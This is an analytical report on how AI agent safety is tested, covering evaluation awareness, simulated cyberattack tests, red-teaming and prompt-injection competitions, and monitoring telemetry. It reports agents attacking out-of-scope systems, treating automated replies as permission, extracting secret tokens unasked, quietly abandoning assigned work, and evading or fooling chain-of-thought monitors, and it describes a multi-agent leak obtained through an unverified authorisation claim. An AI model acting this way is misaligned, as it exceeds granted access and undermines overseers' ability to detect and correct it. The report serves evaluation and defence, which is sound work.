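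Agents can also look for evidence that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Removing obvious clues from the prompt would not have been enough to hide this information.

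A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Another model reads the chain of thought and judges whether this happened. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgment does not establish causation, because it relies on interpreting what the tested model wrote.

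An experiment that changes what the model believes would be stronger evidence. Apollo's data-labelling test did a version of this, although it varied the stakes rather than the signs of testing. In 20,000 further runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified no labels. The original rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. Evaluators could vary clues about testing in the same way.

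### AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's pre-release tests of Astra illustrate most of these problems. AISI based a new evaluation on real cases in which models had carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every tool call, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI also turned off the classifiers that would normally block this activity.

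GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card, published earlier in September, reports such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) in what appears to be the same evaluation. The 29.2 and 12 per cent figures may differ because of different test versions or counting methods.

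OpenAI reports that the 60 cases fell to 2 in 500 runs when AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Clearer instructions therefore help, but they did not prevent every attack.

Astra often asked for permission before acting, which neither of the older models did. The reply was an automated instruction to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The coding agent could face much the same situation at night, when nobody is there to answer. A test in which a simulated user promptly refuses would give a more favourable result.

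AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that its targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave towards real systems. But OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could therefore still attack real ones.

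An accident at AISI provides some evidence from outside a simulation. Over four days in July 2026, agents with live internet access went beyond their task while AISI was comparing seven models on two simulated networks. AISI counted 19 instances in 122 attempts, including some that targeted real people and organisations, according to its technical report as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog. In the most serious instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

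AISI could not tell how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The conditions were also unusually permissive. According to OpenAI, AISI had disabled the model's cyber classifiers and had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. The accident shows that agents can do this to real targets, but not that Astra would do it nearly as often as it did in simulation.

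The 29.2 per cent figure is best read as a warning about what happens if the safeguards on the released version of Astra fail. The rate of real attacks depends on how often an agent meets a situation like the one AISI built, how often it then attacks, and how often the safeguards fail to stop it. AISI estimated only how often the model attacks in that situation. If, purely for illustration, such a situation arose in one task in 10,000 and the safeguards stopped 99 per cent of attacks, AISI's rate would imply a successful attack about once in every 3.4 million tasks. If the safeguards stopped only half, it would imply about one in every 68,000 tasks.

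OpenAI treats misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model as the two routes to severe cyber harm that Astra's safeguards must cover. AISI expects those safeguards to block the behaviour it saw, but says sandboxing and monitoring may also be necessary. It warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping sandboxes and harder to oversee.

AISI's results also cast doubt on OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In OpenAI's test of restraint on very hard ExploitGym tasks, Sol mounted a substantial attack on planted, out-of-scope infrastructure in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In AISI's test, Astra did worse than Sol. Skill may explain part of the difference, because AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned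 attack activity more often. It is more likely that Astra shows restraint only in certain situations, and that neither test alone supports a general ranking.

### Tests built from real usage

One response is to build tests from real work, but what the results mean depends on how the developer selects that work. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, for example, use conversations representative of difficult examples in its production data. The conversations are realistic, but OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

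To estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given Codex. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra produce the final turn, using the production harness and system prompt. Another language model simulated the tools' responses, using a reconstructed workspace where it could run code. A monitor then graded the result for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI did the same with Sol, so both models faced the same situations.

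Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063 per cent of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135 per cent). Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read messages without asking. For a company worried about its coding agent and stray credentials, the higher rate of credential flags matters more than the overall improvement.

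OpenAI also checked whether the replays were realistic by showing GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated runs and asking which was real. Sol chose the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Reasoning about grading or monitoring was about as common in the simulation as in production.

But Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. OpenAI gives more weight to the 42.6 per cent figure because a mixture of models produced the original traffic. However, that figure measures whether Sol could spot a simulation, and the result depends on whether Astra could. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severity-3 flags. This is good evidence that the improvement did not come from awareness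 that the models mentioned, but it does not rule out an effect from awareness that Astra kept unstated.

OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and it also found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because misbehaviour was harder to see.

Replaying only the final turn also misses much of what makes agents risky. Astra started from a point other models had reached, so the test could not show how it might go wrong over several hundred steps of its own. OpenAI says the results are a better guide to relative changes inside the company than to safety among outside customers, who use the model differently.

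Rare events are even harder to assess. With no severity-4 flags in 54,218 tasks, the true rate of such flags could be as high as one in about 18,000. A larger sample would tighten that bound, but only for the kinds of work already in the records. People are likely to give a more capable model longer and harder tasks, and the records contain few of those before the model is in use.

Tests based on past incidents, such as AISI's, can fill part of this gap by recreating situations that ordinary records seldom contain, but they depend on someone having seen the failure before. AISI calls finding failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

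The company with the coding agent would face the same problem. It could learn a good deal about ordinary repairs by replaying last year's broken builds with a new model. Once the agent gained internet access, though, engineers would have to write new tests by hand, perhaps based on incidents at other companies, or supervise the agent on a small amount of work until they had records of their own.

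## What red teaming can and cannot show

Tests built from past work or incidents cover only failures that someone has already seen or imagined. Red teams look for other failures, and they spend most of their time on approaches that look promising. They can show that a failure is possible, but their results are a poor guide to how often it happens because they deliberately avoid typical inputs.

Red teaming can show that an attack on a system is possible. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use a kind of "existence proof" and accept it. They object when people treat the results as a measurement, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks (or of attack goals) that succeed. Researchers use this rate to claim that one system is safer than another, often when the two systems' rates measure different things.

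### From threat model to retest

A red-teaming exercise starts with a threat model. For the coding agent, the attacker might be someone who can comment on the company's issue tracker and wants a credential from the build machine. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated red-teaming tools, includes almost the same scenario. The target is Letta Code, an open-source coding agent that can read credentials on the machine where it runs, and the attacker is an ordinary collaborator on a private repository. Each scenario in the benchmark specifies the application and its starting state, the security policy, the attacker's goal, what the attacker may do, and the check that decides whether the attack worked. In the Letta Code scenario, the attacker could post ten messages in a single thread and succeeded only if a real credential appeared in a reply.

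The company and the red team also have to agree on how much access the team gets. A team that knows the system prompt and has read the monitoring code will find more in a week than one that works through the public interface. Its findings may overstate what an outside attacker could do in a week, but an attacker can spend longer looking for weaknesses.

The rules of a red-team exercise set out which systems are off limits, what to do if a real secret turns up, and what counts as a failure. A vague definition of failure can invalidate the result. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts from a published study intended to test for forbidden political content. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

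Once an attack seems to work, the team should reset the environment and try it again. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks from a public competition and found that some failed the second time, even against the same model. An attack that works half the time is still a serious failure, but engineers need to know its success rate before they test a repair. Even if the repair did nothing, a single retest would be clean half the time, and five in a row would be clean about 3 per cent of the time. If the attack originally worked in one run out of five, engineers would need 16 clean runs for similar confidence.

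The team should also check that the attacks it counts as successes did succeed, especially when success is rare. Suppose 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed, and an automated judge correctly counts 90 per cent of those as successes but also counts 1 per cent of the failures. The measured success rate would be about 1.4 per cent, and roughly two in three reported successes would be false. Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by inspecting what happened in the application. If an agent's output indicates that it leaked a secret, they check whether the secret appears somewhere the attacker can read it.

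The last steps in red teaming are to repair the system and test it again. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) says organisations should track each finding, set priorities by risk, fix the problem and verify that the fix has not caused a new one. It argues that red teaming without these steps is merely performative. A retest should include new versions of the attack, since a repair may block only the wording that the team used.

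### Attacks on the model, the agent and the safeguards

A red team can attack the model by itself, the whole agent with its tools and permissions, or the safeguards around it. A good result for the model may be only weak evidence that the agent can withstand attack.

Zhou and colleagues give an example from Clawith, a platform on which companies run several agents. One agent served ordinary staff and could message a private agent that held a confidential memo about an acquisition. Promptfoo, an automated red-teaming tool, posed as an ordinary employee and obtained the memo's figures with five messages. The staff-facing agent refused at first but later accepted an unverified claim of authorisation. It then asked the private agent for the figures without mentioning who wanted them, and the private agent supplied them. A red team that attacked only the underlying model could not have found this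 leak, because it depended on the connection between the agents. A permission check on that connection could stop the leak however the agents behaved, so the fix may not involve the model either.

In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and information, and its staff answered his questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had patched by the time METR announced the work. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

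Much of this stayed private. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some METR staff saw a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May, in its *Frontier Risk Report*. There are good reasons not to publish working attacks on a live monitoring system, but outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement of how serious the vulnerabilities were. The exercise is strong evidence that the safeguards had gaps, but much weaker evidence about how many remain, particularly in the systems Rein did not examine.

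### How results depend on effort

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. An attack that almost always fails can therefore be nearly certain to succeed at least once if an attacker repeats it enough times.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
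| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

An attack success rate means little unless the developer also states how many attempts the attacker gets. A developer could truthfully say that an agent resists 99.5 per cent of attacks when the attacker gets one attempt, or that the same agent fails 99.3 per cent of the time when the attacker gets 1,000.

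Published comparisons of attack methods sometimes give one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method of attacking a chatbot and 31 per cent for a rival method. The first figure was based on the most promising of 392 responses per goal, and the second on a single response. With 392 tries, even a 1 per cent chance of success per response gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one success.

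They then sent plain harmful requests to one of the models, Llama 2 7B, without special techniques. With the model's randomness set high and 50 tries per request, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. In another study, the best of 17 specialised methods reached 88 per cent on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the apparent effectiveness of such methods may come from repeated attempts.

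The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because attackers learn from their failures. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revises its attack after each attempt. In simulated customer-management software, it succeeded in about 37 per cent of cases at the first iteration, over 85 per cent within three, and nearly all after ten. Three independent attempts, each with a 37 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one success only about 75 per cent of the time.

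Counting successful attacks also doesn't show how varied they are, since 1,000 of them may all use the same trick. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that red teams should also look for many substantially different attacks, because developers need that variety to train and test defences. A red team's report would be more useful if it gave the number of distinct weaknesses found, along with the number of attempts, the time spent and the access allowed.

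### Two public competitions

The AI security company Gray Swan and AISI ran the public competition that produced the 60,000 exploits mentioned earlier. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the design. For a month in March and April 2025, participants attacked agents that had simulated tools and competed for $171,800 in prizes. The organisers hid the models' names and introduced new target behaviours each week. Automated judges scored the attacks, and experts from the British and American government institutes settled appeals that needed closer review.

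Gray Swan later ran a second competition with several AI developers and both institutes. It covered only indirect prompt injection, which reaches the agent through content such as an email or a code comment rather than direct chat. In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply to the user.

| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
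| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | About 3.2 |

In the first competition, participants made every model violate its policy on every type of target behaviour. The success rate was 27.1 per cent for indirect attacks, 5.7 per cent for direct attacks and 12.7 per cent overall. The overall rate is higher than the 3.4 per cent in the table, probably because the organisers divided successes by user sessions, each of which can include several attempts. Readers could form quite different impressions of the competition depending on which of these two rates they saw.

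Gray Swan then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attack caused a violation for 20 to 60 per cent of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, the figure was close to 100 per cent for most models. Most of the models were from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. Attacks also often transferred between models, which may remain true of newer models. A company that uses a second model to check its coding agent can't assume that the checker will resist an attack that fools the agent.

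In the second competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading them as measures of security in real deployments. Participants chose which scenarios and models to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

The figures for Opus 4.5 also show how an average can hide where the weaknesses are. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it. If they had spread these evenly over the 37 scenarios in the final results, and each attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Uneven effort may account for some of the gap, but Opus 4.5 was probably much weaker in some scenarios than in others. An engineer would want to know which scenarios those were, because an agent's owner can sometimes avoid using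 it in a weak setting.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because the participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to cause. Real attackers usually know less, but they may search harder or have better tools, and the bound does not account for that.

### Automated and human red teams

OpenAI has since used a version of the same competition to test an automated attacker. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains by having it attack other models. GPT-Red is rewarded for causing a genuine failure, while the defending models are rewarded for resisting and still finishing their tasks. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded on 84 per cent of scenarios it had not seen in training. Human red teamers had succeeded on a small share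 of them.

This comparison comes from OpenAI, and Help Net Security doesn't report how many attempts each side made, so GPT-Red may lead partly because it made more of them. But real attackers can automate too, and a developer that relied on the human results would have badly underestimated the threat. After practising on a simulated version, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine at OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

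OpenAI trains its production models on GPT-Red's attacks. One technique that succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time now succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 per cent of the time. Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That is a large improvement, but if the rate stayed constant, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Because Sol was trained extensively on GPT-Red's attacks, OpenAI should retest it with attackers that played no part in its training.

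Other comparisons show a smaller advantage for automation. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. People who automate their attacks may already be more skilled, which would explain some of the difference. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in hacking challenges that did not involve attacks on AI agents, teams with AI assistance were faster, but the top human team still solved more.

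Automation's clearest advantage is speed. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes a single operator using an agent to run 674 attacks in about three hours, with a success rate of 85 per cent. The target was Llama Scout, a mid-size model from April 2025, and a full assessment would have taken days. The developers also found that the attacking agent sometimes refused to prepare legitimate tests because it treated the operator's goal as harmful. Unnoticed refusals could make it look as if the target had resisted attacks that never ran.

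People and automated systems also need different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that human red teamers can use judgement to turn context into an attack strategy but are limited to simple interfaces and targets. Automated agents can work with any interface but need detailed instructions about how to attack. The company with the coding agent could reasonably have people study how its engineers use the agent and decide what is worth attacking, then have automated tools try thousands of variations. Gray Swan still sees a market for contests and relaunched its own in October 2026 with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

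### What testing the model leaves out

Better attackers will still miss problems in the parts of a system they don't examine. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in models and neglects the organisations, users and other software around them. They trace the practice to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Military red teams later took on the wider job of challenging the assumptions behind a plan. Majumdar and colleagues want AI developers to do the same at every stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to its retirement. At the start, a red team might ask whether the task needs AI at all. During design, it might ask whether the planned human oversight is practical.

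A red team that attacks only the coding agent's model will not discover that engineers leave production credentials on the build machine because the approved way of storing them is slow. It also will not learn that the person who approves the agent's changes each morning has 60 of them to read before a nine o'clock meeting, or that nobody on the night shift knows how to stop the agent. Any of these problems could matter more than a new prompt injection. A red team would find them by talking to people and watching them work, so it needs members who know the business as well as members who can break software.

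The paper by Majumdar and colleagues mainly argues for a proposed framework and does not test whether broader exercises find more serious problems. Stretching the term "red teaming" also has a drawback, because a finding such as "the reviewers are overloaded" is harder to reproduce than a leaked credential, and it is harder to tell when it has been fixed. A company that replaced technical attacks with discussions of its assumptions would probably be worse off. But the Clawith leak supports their main point, since it depended on how the company had connected its agents. They also keep attacks on the model as one of two levels of testing, so they are asking developers to add to current practice.

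### When a red team finds nothing

Promptfoo used all ten of its messages against Letta Code and did not obtain a credential. Zhou and colleagues checked every reply and found no leak. They conclude only that the tool did not demonstrate the attack under those conditions. The agent may have been secure against this attacker, or the tool may not have been good enough to expose a weakness.

A clean red-teaming result can depend on how many messages the attacker is allowed. In the Clawith exercise, Promptfoo had a limit of five messages and succeeded on the fifth. With a limit of four, the same tool attacking the same agents would have produced a clean result.

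Larger exercises have the same problem. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a baseline test in which an automated attacker made 50 attempts at each of 21 scenarios and never succeeded in three of them. Even if the attempts were independent, the bound for clean runs given earlier would allow a success rate of up to about 6 per cent in each of those three scenarios. The bound also applies only to that attacker, and a better attacker might succeed much more often.

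A clean red-team report is stronger evidence that a system has no serious flaw if the team would probably have found one, but the report may not show how likely that was. Suppose engineers think there is a 50 per cent chance that the system has a serious flaw. If the team would find such a flaw only 20 per cent of the time, a clean report should lower the engineers' estimate to about 44 per cent. If the team would find it 90 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 9 per cent.

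A company can estimate the team's detection rate by planting flaws that the team does not know about. It might add 20 to a copy of its build system, including a credential with excessive permissions and a monitor that ignores one type of tool call. If the team finds 18, its estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 68 to 99 per cent. If it finds only three, then a report from the team that lists no flaws is very weak evidence that a system has none.

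In *GreyZone*, Zhou and colleagues can compare several tools on the same scenarios, but if every tool finds nothing, they cannot tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers at Anthropic came closer to solving this problem when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to work out what it was.

Planted flaws are only useful if they are about as hard to find as real ones. People tend to plant flaws they can imagine, but the ones that worry them most are those they haven't imagined, so the detection rate for planted flaws will probably overstate the rate for real ones. The company also needs to plant flaws in each part of the system, because a team that finds every weakness in how the agent handles emails may still not know how to test the monitor.

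Old flaws make good candidates because they are at least real. The company could take the problems it repaired last year, put them back into a copy of the build system, and have the red team attack the copy without telling the team what to look for. It should choose a team that did not help with the original repairs.

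## What internal telemetry records and misses

Internal telemetry is the only one of the four methods that measures how often something happens in real use, and it can also record behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Even a red team exercise that found every planted flaw would not show how often the company's coding agent uses a stray credential on an ordinary night.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports measurements from about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people decided most of what to do and Claude decided most of how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. Anthropic could not have learned this from an evaluation that gives every model the same instructions.

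A sample of this size is large enough to measure fairly rare events. If agents misused credentials in one session in 10,000, the sample would contain about 40 cases, enough to estimate the rate at roughly 0.7 to 1.4 per 10,000. If they did so in one session in a million, the sample would probably contain no cases. Both figures assume that analysts recognise every case.

Records of real use can also correct a threat model. In a threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic sees more risk in attackers using AI at every stage of an attack than in AI developing exploits at scale, which is what many commentators mainly worry about. Using AI at every stage lets attackers work faster and more widely with fewer resources. A developer who chose its tests from the public debate alone could have missed this risk. The cases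 do not establish how common misuse is, because they include only what Anthropic noticed.

### One login, from action to response

Suppose the coding agent finds an administrator password on the build machine at two in the morning and logs in to the company's package server, although its task doesn't involve that server. Several steps must succeed before anyone responds.

The harness records the agent's tool calls, but if the agent logged in through a script, the harness may have recorded only the script's name. The package server records the login as an administrator's, with no sign that an agent was responsible. To trace the login to the agent, an engineer needs both records and something that links them, such as a session number. The company also has to store the records somewhere safe. If it keeps them on the build machine and wipes the machine after each run, they will be lost.

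A detector, which may be a fixed rule or another AI model, has to examine the records and flag the login. The flag then has to reach a person as an alert. That person triages the alert by deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. Engineers sometimes log in to the package server as administrators for good reasons, so the reviewer could easily dismiss this alert. If the reviewer recognizes that it is real, someone still has to stop the agent, change the password and find out what the agent did on the server.

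Losses at each stage compound. Suppose 1,000 problems like this happen in a year. The company records and examines 99 per cent of the agent's activity, its detector flags 80 per cent of the problems in that activity, and its reviewers judge half of the real alerts correctly. The company then acts on about 400 of the 1,000 problems (0.99 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.4). The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

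| Scenario | Problems examined | Problems flagged | Problems acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 990 | 792 | 396 |
| Coverage rises to 100% | 1,000 | 800 | 400 |
| Recall rises to 90% | 990 | 891 | About 446 |
| Correct triage rises to 90% | 990 | 792 | About 713 |
| Half of all problems fall in the unexamined 1% | 500 | 400 | 200 |

In this example, better triage helps far more than better coverage. But the first four rows assume that problems are no more common in the unexamined 1 per cent than elsewhere. Problems may well be more common there, because activity that escapes the logs is likely to involve new tools, unusual permissions or systems that nobody considered part of the deployment. Coverage in the last row is 99 per cent, as in the first, but the company acts on half as many problems.

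A live monitor checks an action before it takes effect and can block it, while an offline monitor reads the record afterwards. If an agent takes a harmful action at two in the morning and the offline monitor runs at six, the company will respond at least four hours late, even if it handles the alert perfectly.

### Why most alerts are false

Detectors also flag harmless activity. When real problems are rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber them.

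If a developer runs 10 million agent sessions a month and 100 of them contain a real problem, a detector with 80 per cent recall and a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate will flag 80 of those 100 sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.8 per cent, and reviewers have to read about 126 alerts for each real problem they find. At five minutes each, reviewing all the alerts would take about 840 hours a month, or full-time work for about five people.

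This detector classifies about 99.9 per cent of sessions correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.999 per cent correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless as a measure of monitoring.

The developer could raise the threshold for an alert, which would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems. It could also have a second, more careful detector check every flag. If that detector keeps 90 per cent of the real problems and 1 per cent of the false alarms, reviewers receive 72 real problems and about 100 false ones. Reviewers can manage that number, but 28 of the 100 real problems never reach them.

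Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. Participants in NIST's monitoring workshops asked how human review should work alongside AI judges as use grows, and some said it was unclear what anyone should do after a monitor detects an anomaly. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring.

Precision is fairly easy to measure because reviewers read the flags anyway. Recall is harder, because the developer has to know how many problems the detector missed. In the example, the 20 missed problems lie among almost 10 million unflagged sessions, and a reviewer picking sessions at random would have to read about 500,000 to find one.

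Researchers can get around this by creating artificial cases. METR gave agents a second task to pursue alongside a normal one and asked another model to flag any agent that pursued it. Detection depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent. A company that upgrades its agent but keeps the old monitor may therefore have lower recall than its last test indicated. As with planted flaws, the detection rate for artificial cases is probably higher than the rate for real ones.

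How much of the monitoring system a test covers also matters. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Three days later, it clarified that it had red-teamed one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

### Published figures and their denominators

A monitoring figure is hard to interpret unless the developer states what the monitoring examined. In one of the better-documented examples, Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did.

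Anthropic found three of the incidents in July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had used AI agents to search for these transcripts, but they missed some. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across the missed transcripts and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It had held the record of that incident for about seven months, but the scan had not covered it, so a better detector would not have helped.

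In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. No one could answer either question from the number of runs alone.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic did not notice the incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old transcripts. This is a fair criticism of monitoring that was supposed to catch such behaviour at the time. However, thezvi treats all 141,006 runs as having had open internet access, whereas Anthropic says only that it believed Claude could have obtained access in them.

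Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents give only a rough estimate of the search's recall. A search that caught only 47 per cent of such incidents would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all four. The first stage would also have missed any harm that left no sign of internet access.

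Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers for Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous autonomous actions, would have blocked two. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors catch these behaviours "reliably", but doesn't give a rate. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so even a monitor that checked every few hours might have interrupted the agent. But Anthropic already knew what the incidents looked like when it ran these tests, so the results are a poor guide to how often the monitors would catch new kinds of failure.

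Information from other companies is less specific. METR's study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI found that their monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. METR's summary gives no catch rates. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and let them redact non-public information about themselves. Outsiders therefore have good reason to think some of the monitoring was weak, but they cannot tell which companies were responsible for it.

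### The chain of thought as a record

An action log may establish that the coding agent logged in to the package server, and the agent's chain of thought may show why. The agent might have written that the approved route was down, or that it had found an instruction in a package description to use the password. If it wrote out a plan before acting, a live monitor would also have had more time to intervene.

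Some of the best evidence for reading a model's reasoning comes from David Rein's red-teaming of Anthropic's monitors. Rein acted in place of an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But according to METR, the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also read the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks. METR found that the most advanced models in early 2026 still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and concluded that they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

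This conclusion weakens as models do more without writing down their reasoning. Using a password already on the build machine might take an engineer two minutes, which is well below the low estimate of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without written reasoning.

Written reasoning can also include information that the usual metrics miss. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's August risk report, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents searched for training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. One agent decided to stop looking for new techniques and wrote its decision in a notebook shared by all the agents, and others followed its example. The automated scores stayed normal. Researchers discovered the refusal only after three days, when someone thought progress was slow and opened the notebook.

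People and monitors can give too much weight to what a model writes. In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read the chain of thought, caught the other three incidents but would have missed this one because they relied on the model's reasoning that the harm was not real.

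Anthropic's staff had also relied too much on what the model wrote. In July they reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. When they later edited the evidence in the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. A second monitor that sees only the agent's actions could reduce this problem. It would have less context, but the agent's explanation could not influence it.

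Training can make the chain of thought less reliable. If a grader can read it, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a better score. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, Anthropic accidentally exposed reasoning to graders several times, at a rate of 5.1 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.2 to 2.7 per cent for other models. The report does not make clear what these are percentages of. Mythos Preview was also noticeably better at hiding forbidden behaviour from monitors that read its reasoning. The exposure may have contributed to this, but it could equally be because Mythos Preview is one of Anthropic's most capable models.

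Using monitors during training creates a similar risk, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags it may learn to avoid being flagged. Anthropic has put a new classifier into its higher-risk training environments and, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

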